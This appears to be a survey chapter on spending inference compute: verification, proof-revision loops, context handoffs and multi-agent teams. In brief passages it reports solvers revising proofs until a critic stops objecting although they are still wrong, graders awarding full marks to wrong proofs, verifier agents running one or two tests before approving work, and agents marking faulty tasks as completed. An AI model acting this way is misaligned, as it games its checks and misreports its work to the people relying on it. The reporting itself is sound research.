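The simplest verifier is the same model, prompted to pick its best answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this with taking the most common answer, using the same eight attempts for both. On two mathematics benchmarks, taking the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with 7 billion, the advantage shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

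### Tree search

Best-of-k scores only finished answers, so it wastes tokens on attempts that go wrong early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how tree search scores partial answers instead: the model proposes several next steps, a verifier scores them, and the search drops the weak branches and continues from the strong ones. Tree of Thoughts brought this approach to language-model reasoning in 2023.

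Scoring an unfinished solution is hard. One method is to have the model continue from a given step many times and record how often it reaches the right answer. Developers can then train a verifier, called a process reward model, to predict that success rate from the partial solution alone.

Organizing the search as a tree may add little when the verifier gives good feedback. *VERITAS* (2026) searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The search phase supplied 17% of the solved theorems with one model and 26% with another. Replacing the tree with a simpler search changed the number of solved theorems by at most two. After the first round of search, continuing from the steps that Lean had already confirmed helped more, adding 8 theorems with one model and 13 with the other.

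### How to spend a fixed budget

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked which procedure makes the best use of a given amount of inference compute. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise answers or to score individual steps. They sorted mathematics problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best procedure for each level.

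On easier problems, revising one answer repeatedly could beat making several independent attempts, probably because the first answer was already close. Harder problems tended to need fresh attempts or tree search, which try different approaches. Matching the procedure to the difficulty gave the same accuracy as best-of-k with about a quarter of the compute. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, giving it extra inference compute could also beat using a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little, and using a larger model worked better.

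The fourfold saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty, and 2,048 attempts per problem is far more than most users would pay for. Other methods use signals that take less compute to obtain. Some stop sampling once the answers agree strongly enough, according to *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026).

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning procedures on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems, generating more than 30 billion tokens. No procedure was best in every case, because the right choice depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) concludes that additional independent attempts bring diminishing gains in coverage, which is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. It also concludes that verification determines how many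 of those problems the system ends up answering correctly.

### A system that revises its own proofs

A system from NVIDIA that combines most of these procedures reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without a proof checker, other tools or internet access. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses three versions of the model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one with further reinforcement learning on proofs, and one fine-tuned on examples of writing, checking and revising proofs. The system runs each problem through the following loop.

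1. Each version writes 128 proofs. Eight different prompts encourage different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for counterexamples.
2. The two specially trained versions judge every proof eight times each. A judgment consists of a critique and a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal error.
3. If all 16 judgments give a proof a score of 1, the system accepts it and stops searching at the end of the round.
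4. Otherwise, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-scoring proofs so far and attaches up to eight critiques to each. Each version writes four revisions of each proof, and the new proofs go back to step 2.
5. After an acceptance or eight rounds, all three versions grade the remaining candidates on the Olympiad's seven-point scale. The system submits the proof with the highest average.

The system scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold cutoff. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens, although the system had found all six submitted proofs within the first 707 million.

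Moshkov and colleagues ran each version alone through a similar loop on 30 other problems, worth 210 points in total, to separate the procedure's effect from the model's. Three outside models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the proofs. The round columns below count only proofs that the system had accepted, and the last column adds its best guess for each remaining problem.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 | With best guesses |
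|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 34 | 114 | 145 | 162 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 137 | 152 | 180 |
| Fine-tuned on proofs | 70 | 126 | 147 | 165 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 167 | 188 |

The rise from round 1 overstates the benefit of revision, because even a good proof scored zero if the system had not yet accepted it. In a separate test that counted the best first-round proof for every problem, the reinforcement-learning version scored about 135 points, which is a fairer starting point. Its score of 180 after eight rounds is still a large improvement with no change to the model.

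Doubling that version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 added only 4 points, for a total of 139. Using about the same number of tokens for 64 attempts from the fine-tuned version instead raised the total to 159. The two versions were trained differently and solved different problems, so their failures were less correlated. The experiment did not test whether revision beats an equal number of fresh attempts over all eight rounds, but the small gain from doubling suggests that fresh attempts alone would have scored much lower.

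The strict acceptance rule also makes sense in this design because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only delays it, since the proof stays in the pool for revision. In an audit of 300 proofs, the rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones and rejected 81% of the correct ones. Accepting a proof with 14 favourable judgments out of 16 would have let through 17% of the incorrect ones.

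Unanimity does not protect against errors that all the judges share. One accepted proof in the audit had a counterexample, but all three versions had given it full marks in every judgment. At the Olympiad, the official graders gave the system's proofs of Problems 3 and 6 one point each. The system's own verifier gave both proofs more than that, and the outside jury did too when it graded them later, even though its three models came from other companies.

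Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, studied how revision leads to this kind of error. The solver rewrites its proof to fix the flaws a critic points out until the critic stops objecting, which can happen while the proof is still wrong. The paper cites tests of an earlier pipeline from *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. On a different set of 30 hard problems, the pipeline's internal grader gave perfect marks to 28 solutions, most of them completely wrong.

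When a proof stalls on an unproved claim, their remedy is to give that claim to fresh model calls that never see the proof. Some calls try to prove the claim and others try to disprove it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full pipeline scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without this stage, the loop of solving and grading scored 34.3%, even though it could use as many tokens on every problem as the full pipeline had used on its hardest one. The pipeline's most striking result, a rise from 23.8% to 85.7% with Claude 4.6 Opus, is weaker evidence for the procedure because it compares the pipeline with a single call.

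The underlying model still limits what a better scaffold can achieve. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) ran five models on the 2026 Olympiad in two agent scaffolds. Moving GLM 5.2 from its provider's coding agent to AutoFyn raised its score from 20.7 to 32.0, though the scaffolds differed in too many ways to identify what caused the gain. None of the 18 runs with models below the frontier solved Problem 3 in either scaffold, while Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest in both.

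### Can models correct themselves?

The success of these loops seems to contradict a well-known objection from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

Revising answers can lower a model's accuracy. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, c the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Revision changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − ad. If a model is right 80% of the time, fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, its accuracy falls by 4 points. An accurate model has more right answers to spoil, so it needs to be good at recognising which answers are right.

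More recently, Mirzaei compared seven methods with self-consistency at equal token use, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The methods included Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, and Reflexion, in which it reflects on its failures and tries again. None reliably beat self-consistency, and methods in which a model inspected its own output scored lower in all 18 comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind. The original Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong, which the smallest model never did.

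Even outside feedback may not help a small model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave small coding models the real error output from their failed programs and found no detectable advantage over uninformative feedback. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, showing a model its failed program lowered the success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points compared with starting again.

Stronger models can make better use of feedback. *VERITAS* solved four fewer theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five fewer with GPT-6 Luna when it hid Lean's error messages from the model. Feedback can also reveal that the goal is wrong. *Magenta* (2026) solved all 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition when it could use Lean's messages to revise its proofs, and 29 when it could only generate new ones. In the one failure, the model's initial answer was wrong, so it was trying to prove a false statement and no new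 proof could have worked.

Another reply to the objection is that models can learn to judge their own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first saw the problem it describes: their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained that verifier on proofs scored by human experts. Because the verifier could give a proof the right score while inventing flaws, they trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for both writing good proofs and assessing them accurately.

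After this training, the model's proofs improved with more rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues measured this with their own verifier, but human experts graded the competition proofs. With a large search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. NVIDIA's loop follows this design.

Models seem to have some ability to self-correct without special training. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' chains of thought and found that the models often corrected them as they continued, including models with no training in long reasoning. However, planted errors may be easier for a model to catch than its own, because they need not reflect anything the model believes.

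*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction helps depends on the task, since a model may be able to check an answer against explicit constraints even when it cannot judge a chain of reasoning. The original objection still applies to a small model that is only prompted to look again. It does not hold for large models that have learned to find flaws and whose scaffolds collect many separate judgments, though nobody has yet repeated Mirzaei's equal-cost comparison on such models.

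## When does breaking a task into steps help?

Breaking a task into steps helps when a single agent would lose more accuracy by keeping the whole task in its context window than a chain of agents would lose by handing work from one to the next. Small steps are also easier to check and repeat, and one system that voted on every step completed more than a million steps without an error. But someone has to find the right steps, and a model may still fail at even a very small one.

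### Compounding error

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps its chance is about 0.004%. If p is the accuracy per step, success over t steps is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this to give the longest task, H, that a model can complete with success rate s:

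H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 690 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of separate questions, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally reliable and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Agents do correct some mistakes, for example when a test fails, so the formula can be too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because errors may become more frequent during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. Each turn, they named one word and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best in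 this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. When it contained only correct totals, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made, which the paper calls self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. For the other models, removing earlier turns from the context reduced it. A fresh context therefore has the advantage of leaving out old mistakes, regardless of its length.

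### Ways to divide a task

The simplest form of decomposition is to plan and then execute. *The Prompt Report* (2024) describes Plan-and-Solve prompting, which uses a single instruction to have the model devise a plan before carrying it out. Scaffolds often split planning and execution into separate calls. Planning first works best when the model can foresee the steps, because a plan written before the agent has opened any files may rest on wrong guesses.

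*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) has the model list simpler subproblems and then solve them in order, starting with the easiest and adding each answer to the prompt for the next. To find how many trips fit into an afternoon, for example, the model first works out how long each trip takes.

With recursive splitting, a subproblem that is still too hard goes to a new call, which can divide it again. Each call returns its answer to the call that made it, until the original call can combine the results. Replacing a nearly full context with a summary divides the run by time instead of by subject, so nobody needs to understand the task's structure in advance, but the split may interrupt the work at a bad point.

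### What a long context does to accuracy

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. Every model was less accurate with the longer input, though the size of the drop varied widely. With the longer input, the rate at which GLM 4.5 Air invented answers about things that were not in the documents rose from 3% to 12%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 42% to 54%.

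Some recent models handle long contexts better. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of linked facts, increased the context from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but the test was too small to distinguish this drop from chance. In *General Decision Models* (2026), however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 both lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

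Models' performance declines at shorter input lengths when tasks are harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that frontier models did well on some tasks with 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's performance deteriorated sharply between 14 and 16 levels of deduction, and GPT-5.5's declined at 20 to 22, both well within the models' context windows. The inputs also grew longer with each level, so this test can't separate the effects of length and difficulty.

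Researchers disagree about whether long input lowers accuracy by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reported that accuracy fell even when the model could find everything relevant and the researchers had hidden all the distracting text from it. Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that competing information matters far more than length when the task is to look something up. In Liu's experiment, a small Qwen model had to recall a code number from a single sentence. It was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around that sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the surrounding text consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave the same item a different code.

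A model divides a fixed amount of attention among everything in its context, so near-copies of the evidence draw attention away from the evidence itself. Liu also repeated the earlier method of hiding the filler from the model while keeping its positions. This lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did no harm when the model could see it, so the method may have caused much of the reported damage. The lookup tests used only models with up to 3 billion parameters. In a separate test of general knowledge, long stretches of blank space did lower accuracy. The result is still relevant to agents, whose contexts tend to collect old versions of files, abandoned guesses and outdated test results.

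A long context can also make a model follow its instructions less reliably. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The model got the wrong number about 5% of the time at every length, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5% (51 of 200). Of those 51 responses, 47 had the right number, but a program that looked for the answer line would have rejected all 51.

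### Clearing the context

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in long web searches, agents increasingly stopped without an answer or gave one they had marked as uncertain as failed searches accumulated. This happened long before the context window was full, even on questions the agents could usually answer. Telling them to keep searching made almost no difference. The share of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs that ended this way went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

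Changing what stayed in the context worked better. The table shows average accuracy on three search benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarise at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Keep only the latest tool results | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Keep the latest results, and summarise at a set length | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Subagents that return summaries | 64.9% | 57.5% |

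Subagents were the best of these four methods for Qwen but the worst for GLM-4.7, which Xia and colleagues attribute to GLM-4.7's weaker ability as an agent. On BrowseComp, subagents raised Qwen's accuracy from 35% to 54%, but Qwen also searched more, averaging 57 tool calls per run instead of 22. On benchmarks where agents rarely stopped early, several independent ReAct runs could match or beat subagents with the same number of tool calls, once the researchers had discarded the runs that ended in failure or doubt.

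Anthropic saw a related problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit. Summarising the conversation in place was not enough, so Anthropic had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a structured handoff. The handoff had to contain everything the new agent needed.

Any summary has to leave out details before anyone knows which ones the rest of the task will require. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold that avoids this by storing the full text as a variable in a programming environment and never loading all of it into the model's context. The scaffold gives the model only the text's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the results. A short loop can launch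 thousands of these calls, and the original text stays available throughout.

The benefit depended on how much of the text the model had to use. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a 131,000-token list and then combine the classifications. GPT-5 scored 44% alone, 46% with repeated summaries and 56% with recursive calls. On a version that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries, the scores were 0.1, 0.1 and 58 out of 100. The comparison somewhat favours recursion, because the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries while GPT-5-mini handled the recursive calls.

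For questions that depended on a few documents out of a thousand, keeping the text outside the context was enough, and recursion added little. The recursive system scored 91%, the same system without recursive calls scored 88%, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94% when the documents were in a file. Further levels of recursion raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task to 76. However, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, malformed output and runaway token use.

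### The cost of a handoff

Anchan and Sen's main contribution is a model of when the benefit of a fresh context outweighs the information lost in a handoff. They measure both in log-loss, which is −ln(probability of success). Log-losses add from step to step because probabilities multiply, so a total log-loss of G means a success rate of e^(−G).

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. With c tokens in the context, a step has this log-loss:

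g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

At step t the context holds 1,000 + 400t tokens, so the log-loss is 0.007 + 0.002t. The chance of an error is about 0.9% on the first transaction and 19% on the hundredth. Over 20 transactions the log-losses add up to 0.56, so the chance of getting all 20 right is e^(−0.56), or about 57%.

Now suppose that each agent handles five transactions and then writes a 300-token summary for the next. The first agent's log-loss is 0.065. Each later agent has a log-loss of 0.0725, because it also carries the summary, and the handoff adds another 0.02. Four agents therefore have a total of 0.065 + 3 × 0.0925 = 0.3425, which gives a success rate of about 71%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

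| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions | New agent every transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Anchan and Sen chose plausible values for these parameters rather than measuring them, but the example shows how the trade-off works. Let λ be the log-loss that each token of context adds, k the number of tokens added per step, s the length of a summary in tokens, and h the loss at each handoff. A chain that hands off after every step beats a single agent when the number of steps exceeds 2(h + λs)/(λk). For the ledger, this threshold is 21.5, so the chain does better with 22 or more transactions.

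Handing off less often usually works better. An agent that handles m steps pays about λkm/2 per step for the context it accumulates, and its share of the handoff loss is h/m per step. For long tasks, the total is lowest when

m = √(2h / (λk))

For the ledger, this comes to about 4.5 transactions. The best stretch of work for one agent is longer when each handoff causes a larger loss and shorter when accuracy falls faster. If accuracy did not depend on the context, λ would be zero and handoffs would only cause losses. Anchan and Sen use this to explain why some theoretical papers prove that a single agent is always at least as good. Those proofs assume an agent that makes perfect use of its context.

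### Testing the prediction

Anchan and Sen then built a real version of the ledger task for gpt-oss-20b. Some entries cancelled an earlier transaction or released money it had held, but gave only that transaction's number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff note. They first measured one agent's error rate per step, which rose from 2.7% when its context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. Next, they estimated the loss at a handoff by having agents continue from either the full history or a note. They used only these measurements to predict the success rates of one agent and of a chain with five transactions per agent, then compared the predictions with results on 100 ledgers of each length.

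| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. The chain also got the final balance exactly right more often at every length, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%.

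The model predicted the winner correctly, but the experiment did not test the model's most distinctive claim, that one agent is better on short tasks, because the predicted crossover was at 10 transactions and the shortest ledger had 20. The estimate of the handoff loss was so imprecise that its plausible range included zero. The researchers settled on their method of analysis only after all the runs were complete, and they tested only one small language model at a low reasoning setting.

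The task also suited handoffs because the designers knew exactly what later agents would need. No cancellation reached back more than twelve steps, and each note listed every open hold and the last twelve transactions. The chain did better despite reading less text. At 100 transactions, the two systems wrote about the same number of tokens, but the single agent read ten times as many because it reread its growing history at every step.

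### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that breaks a task into the smallest possible steps. The paper tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and returned one move and the resulting position.

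MAKER repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Self-consistency usually votes only once, on the final result. Let p be the chance that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. A sequence of votes that contains n wrong votes and ends with the right answer k ahead has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and has probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k).

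The first sequence is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so a right decision is also (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as a wrong one. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives:

P(one step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

P(all s steps are right) = [1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)]^s

If each vote is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one step in 970,000. That gives about a 34% chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error. A lead of four reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million and raises the chance to about 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. With a lead of four, a step needs about 4.1 votes on average.

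Small steps are essential to this method because the votes have to match exactly. If each agent made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely right, and finding several that agreed would take an impractical number of attempts.

The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, whose short responses were wrong roughly once in a thousand, so a lead of three votes was enough. MAKER also discarded any response that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens. Long responses were wrong about 10% of the time, and discarding them along with the malformed ones reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step took 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed the puzzle without an error.

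The handoffs also had to be almost perfect. In Anchan and Sen's terms, a loss of 0.00001 at each handoff would have reduced the chance of success to about 0.003%. MAKER avoided such losses by passing on the exact position of every disk, which is all the next agent needs.

### Tasks that resist splitting

Meyerson and colleagues gave the models the strategy for the puzzle and decided in advance that each step would be one move. A short computer program could have produced the whole solution. The researchers say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, separately from whether they can devise one. That is a fair purpose, but it means the million-step result is not evidence that models can find a decomposition themselves. In a preliminary experiment, agents recursively divided multiplication problems and voted on how to divide them, with results the researchers call promising.

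Models may fail at a task even when given a ready-made decomposition. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places, and had them make one move per call. With n = 13 the solution takes only 195 moves, but o4-mini never completed it, even when it voted on each move until one option led by three votes. GPT-5.2 with voting succeeded in all its runs at n = 14 and in 96% at n = 16, but in none at n = 15.

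The cause was a few hard steps on which the models were wrong more than half the time. If a model picks the right move 40% of the time, the formula gives a 23% chance that voting selects that move when the winner must lead by three votes, and only 2% when it must lead by ten. Extra votes therefore make errors more likely on these steps. Different models failed on largely different steps, which suggests that mixing models could help.

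When the votes on a move disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's system has the model write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then votes on the disputed move as it appears in these continuations. This helps because a bad move sometimes leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later. The change raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%, and GPT-5.2's at n = 15 from zero to 100%. Asking for one move at a time, the smallest possible step, had therefore divided the task too finely. The system still accepts a wrong move if the first votes for it are unanimous.

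Other tasks are hard to split because one agent would have to pass too much information to the next. An agent taking over a half-finished investigation of a software bug, for example, may need to know which explanations the first agent ruled out and why. Household chores in ALFWorld require much less explanation. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) divides them between one agent that explores and another that acts, and the first only has to report, for instance, that the egg is on the countertop. Voting is also harder for tasks such as producing a design or writing a paragraph, because two good answers will rarely match.

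Decomposition also does little for a model that fails at the individual steps. Anchan and Sen cite an earlier test in which models had to work out investors' transactions from long price tables. A decomposition designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. On the same task, frameworks that automatically organized the work added at most 6.6 points.

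## How do several agents share one job?

In most agent teams, an orchestrator divides the job, gives the parts to subagents and combines their reports. In other designs, agents debate, pick tasks from a shared list, or answer separately and have software pool their results. A team can finish sooner, keep each agent's context short, use different tools for different parts of the job and check its own work. But Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) estimates that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task, so extra computation may account for some of their advantage.

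One task for comparing the designs is a request Anthropic gave its own research system: name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) reports that a single agent failed because it searched slowly, one step at a time, while a team of agents found the answers.

### Pooling separate answers

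In the simplest design, five agents each compile the whole list without seeing one another's work. Ordinary code then merges the lists, perhaps by keeping every name that at least three agents found. This rule removes a name that only one agent invented, but not a mistake that most of the agents share. Strictly speaking, the design becomes a multi-agent system only if another agent reads the five lists and writes the combined one.

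Alternatively, each agent can cover a fifth of the companies, and code can join the five lists. Each agent then has much less to read, but any mistake it makes ends up in the final answer because no other agent has looked at the same companies.

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) tested a single agent and four team designs, including this second version, in 180 configurations. They measured "error amplification", meaning how readily one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. It reached 17.2 for agents that worked on separate parts without communicating and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before combining the results.

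### An orchestrator with subagents

The orchestrator might give each subagent a brief that covers six companies. Each subagent sees only its brief and the web pages it opens, and it returns a list of names. The orchestrator then merges the lists, looks for gaps and sends out more briefs if necessary.

The orchestrator receives the subagents' reports but usually not the pages behind them. If a subagent takes a director's name from an outdated page, the orchestrator will probably miss the error unless the report gives the page's date or contradicts another report. The orchestrator's own mistakes can do more damage. If it leaves a company out of the briefs, that company will be missing from the answer, however well the subagents do their work.

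Subagents also have to share information through the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review where one subagent checks security and another checks the overall architecture. If the first finds a flaw in the login system that affects the second's analysis, the orchestrator has to identify the connection and pass on the right details. After several such handoffs, important details often disappear.

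Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the information each part needs, instead of by type of work. The agent that writes a feature should also write the tests for it, because its context already includes the reasons behind the code. In one experiment with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Testing can still go to a separate agent if that agent only runs the finished program and reports what fails, since this requires almost no information about how the program was written.

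### Trees of planners and workers

An orchestrator with a hundred subagents has to read a hundred reports, which at 2,000 tokens each would take up 200,000 tokens of its context window. A tree reduces this by adding a middle layer. The top planner divides the companies among ten lower planners, each of which directs ten workers and merges their reports. The top planner then reads only ten reports, or about 20,000 tokens.

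Each planner decides how to split its own part, and results move up one level at a time. A detail that a worker finds reaches the top only if two successive summaries include it. If a lower planner misunderstands its instructions, the work of all ten agents below it may be wasted.

Some products don't allow trees of agents. Anthropic's hosted agent platform limits delegation to one level and a session to 25 subagent threads at a time, according to its documentation, *Multiagent orchestration*. For larger jobs, the main agent can write a dynamic workflow, a program that runs many agents in phases and passes results between them. To review a pile of contracts, for example, a workflow could give each contract to one agent and then have a second agent look for anything the first missed. The workflow keeps intermediate results out of the main agent's context, but the main agent can't send follow-up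 questions to the agents in it.

### Debate among equals

In a debate, no agent is in charge. The agents typically answer separately at first, then read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, they settle on a final answer by consensus or a vote. The computation needed rises quickly with the size of the group, because each agent reads every other agent's answer. Five agents do 20 readings per round, and ten do 90.

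Debate can correct a mistake if another agent has evidence against it, but it can also spread one, because an agent with the right answer may abandon it after reading several confident wrong ones. Agreement between agents that have read one another's answers is weaker evidence than agreement between agents that never communicated. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis, a simple vote did better than debate.

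Debate may be more useful when the agents investigate different possibilities. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, suggests giving each of five agents a different theory about why a program keeps exiting and having them try to disprove one another. A single agent that starts with one theory may interpret everything it finds later in light of it. Osmani says several agents find the cause faster, but gives no measurements.

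### Shared task lists, files and databases

Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature when Osmani described them in February 2026, use a shared task list. A lead agent creates the list and starts several teammates, each a full Claude Code session with its own context window. Teammates don't see the lead's earlier conversation, so their starting instructions have to include everything relevant.

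Each task is pending, in progress or completed. Teammates can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are completed. A teammate that finishes a task can claim the next available one without waiting for the lead. A lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task. Teammates can also message each other directly, which Claude Code's ordinary subagents can't do.

In a programming job, agents combine their work in the project's files. The lock protects the task list but not the code, so two teammates who edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. Osmani advises giving each teammate its own set of files. Developers can also give each agent a separate working copy of the repository, which keeps unfinished edits apart. However, lecture slides from UT Austin describe it as a common misunderstanding that separate copies eliminate conflicts. Two changes that each work alone may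 still break the program when merged.

The task list can also spread errors. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. If they mark a task as completed when the work is faulty, others may build on it. Another common problem is that the lead starts doing the work itself instead of waiting for its teammates.

Google's coding product Antigravity has a similar feature in preview. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that divide up a task and work on it at the same time. They coordinate by posting messages that the whole group can read, and a verifier checks the results.

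Agents can also work without a lead by sharing a database. Each agent reads the database, investigates something and adds its findings, which the others can see immediately. If one agent fails, the others can continue, whereas the failure of an orchestrator stops the whole team. According to Anthropic, the main risk is that agents keep responding to each other's notes, using tokens without making progress. These systems need a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings.

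### Four sources of improvement

A team can improve on a single agent in four ways, and each suits different tasks.

- Parallel work saves time when parts of a job don't depend on each other. A team can also use the time to search more widely, and Anthropic considers this thoroughness the main benefit.
- Fresh contexts keep irrelevant material away from the agent that has to reason. In Anthropic's example, a customer's order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens. A subagent reads it and passes on the 50 to 100 tokens that the support agent needs to diagnose a fault.
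- Different tools or information let each agent specialise. An agent that works with three business platforms may have more than 40 tools and confuse similar ones, while three specialists would have 10 to 15 each.
- Independent checking can catch mistakes that the agent that did the work would overlook. It works poorly if the verifier takes shortcuts. Anthropic's most common problem with verifiers was that they ran one or two tests, saw them pass and approved the work, so it recommends explicitly telling them to run every test.

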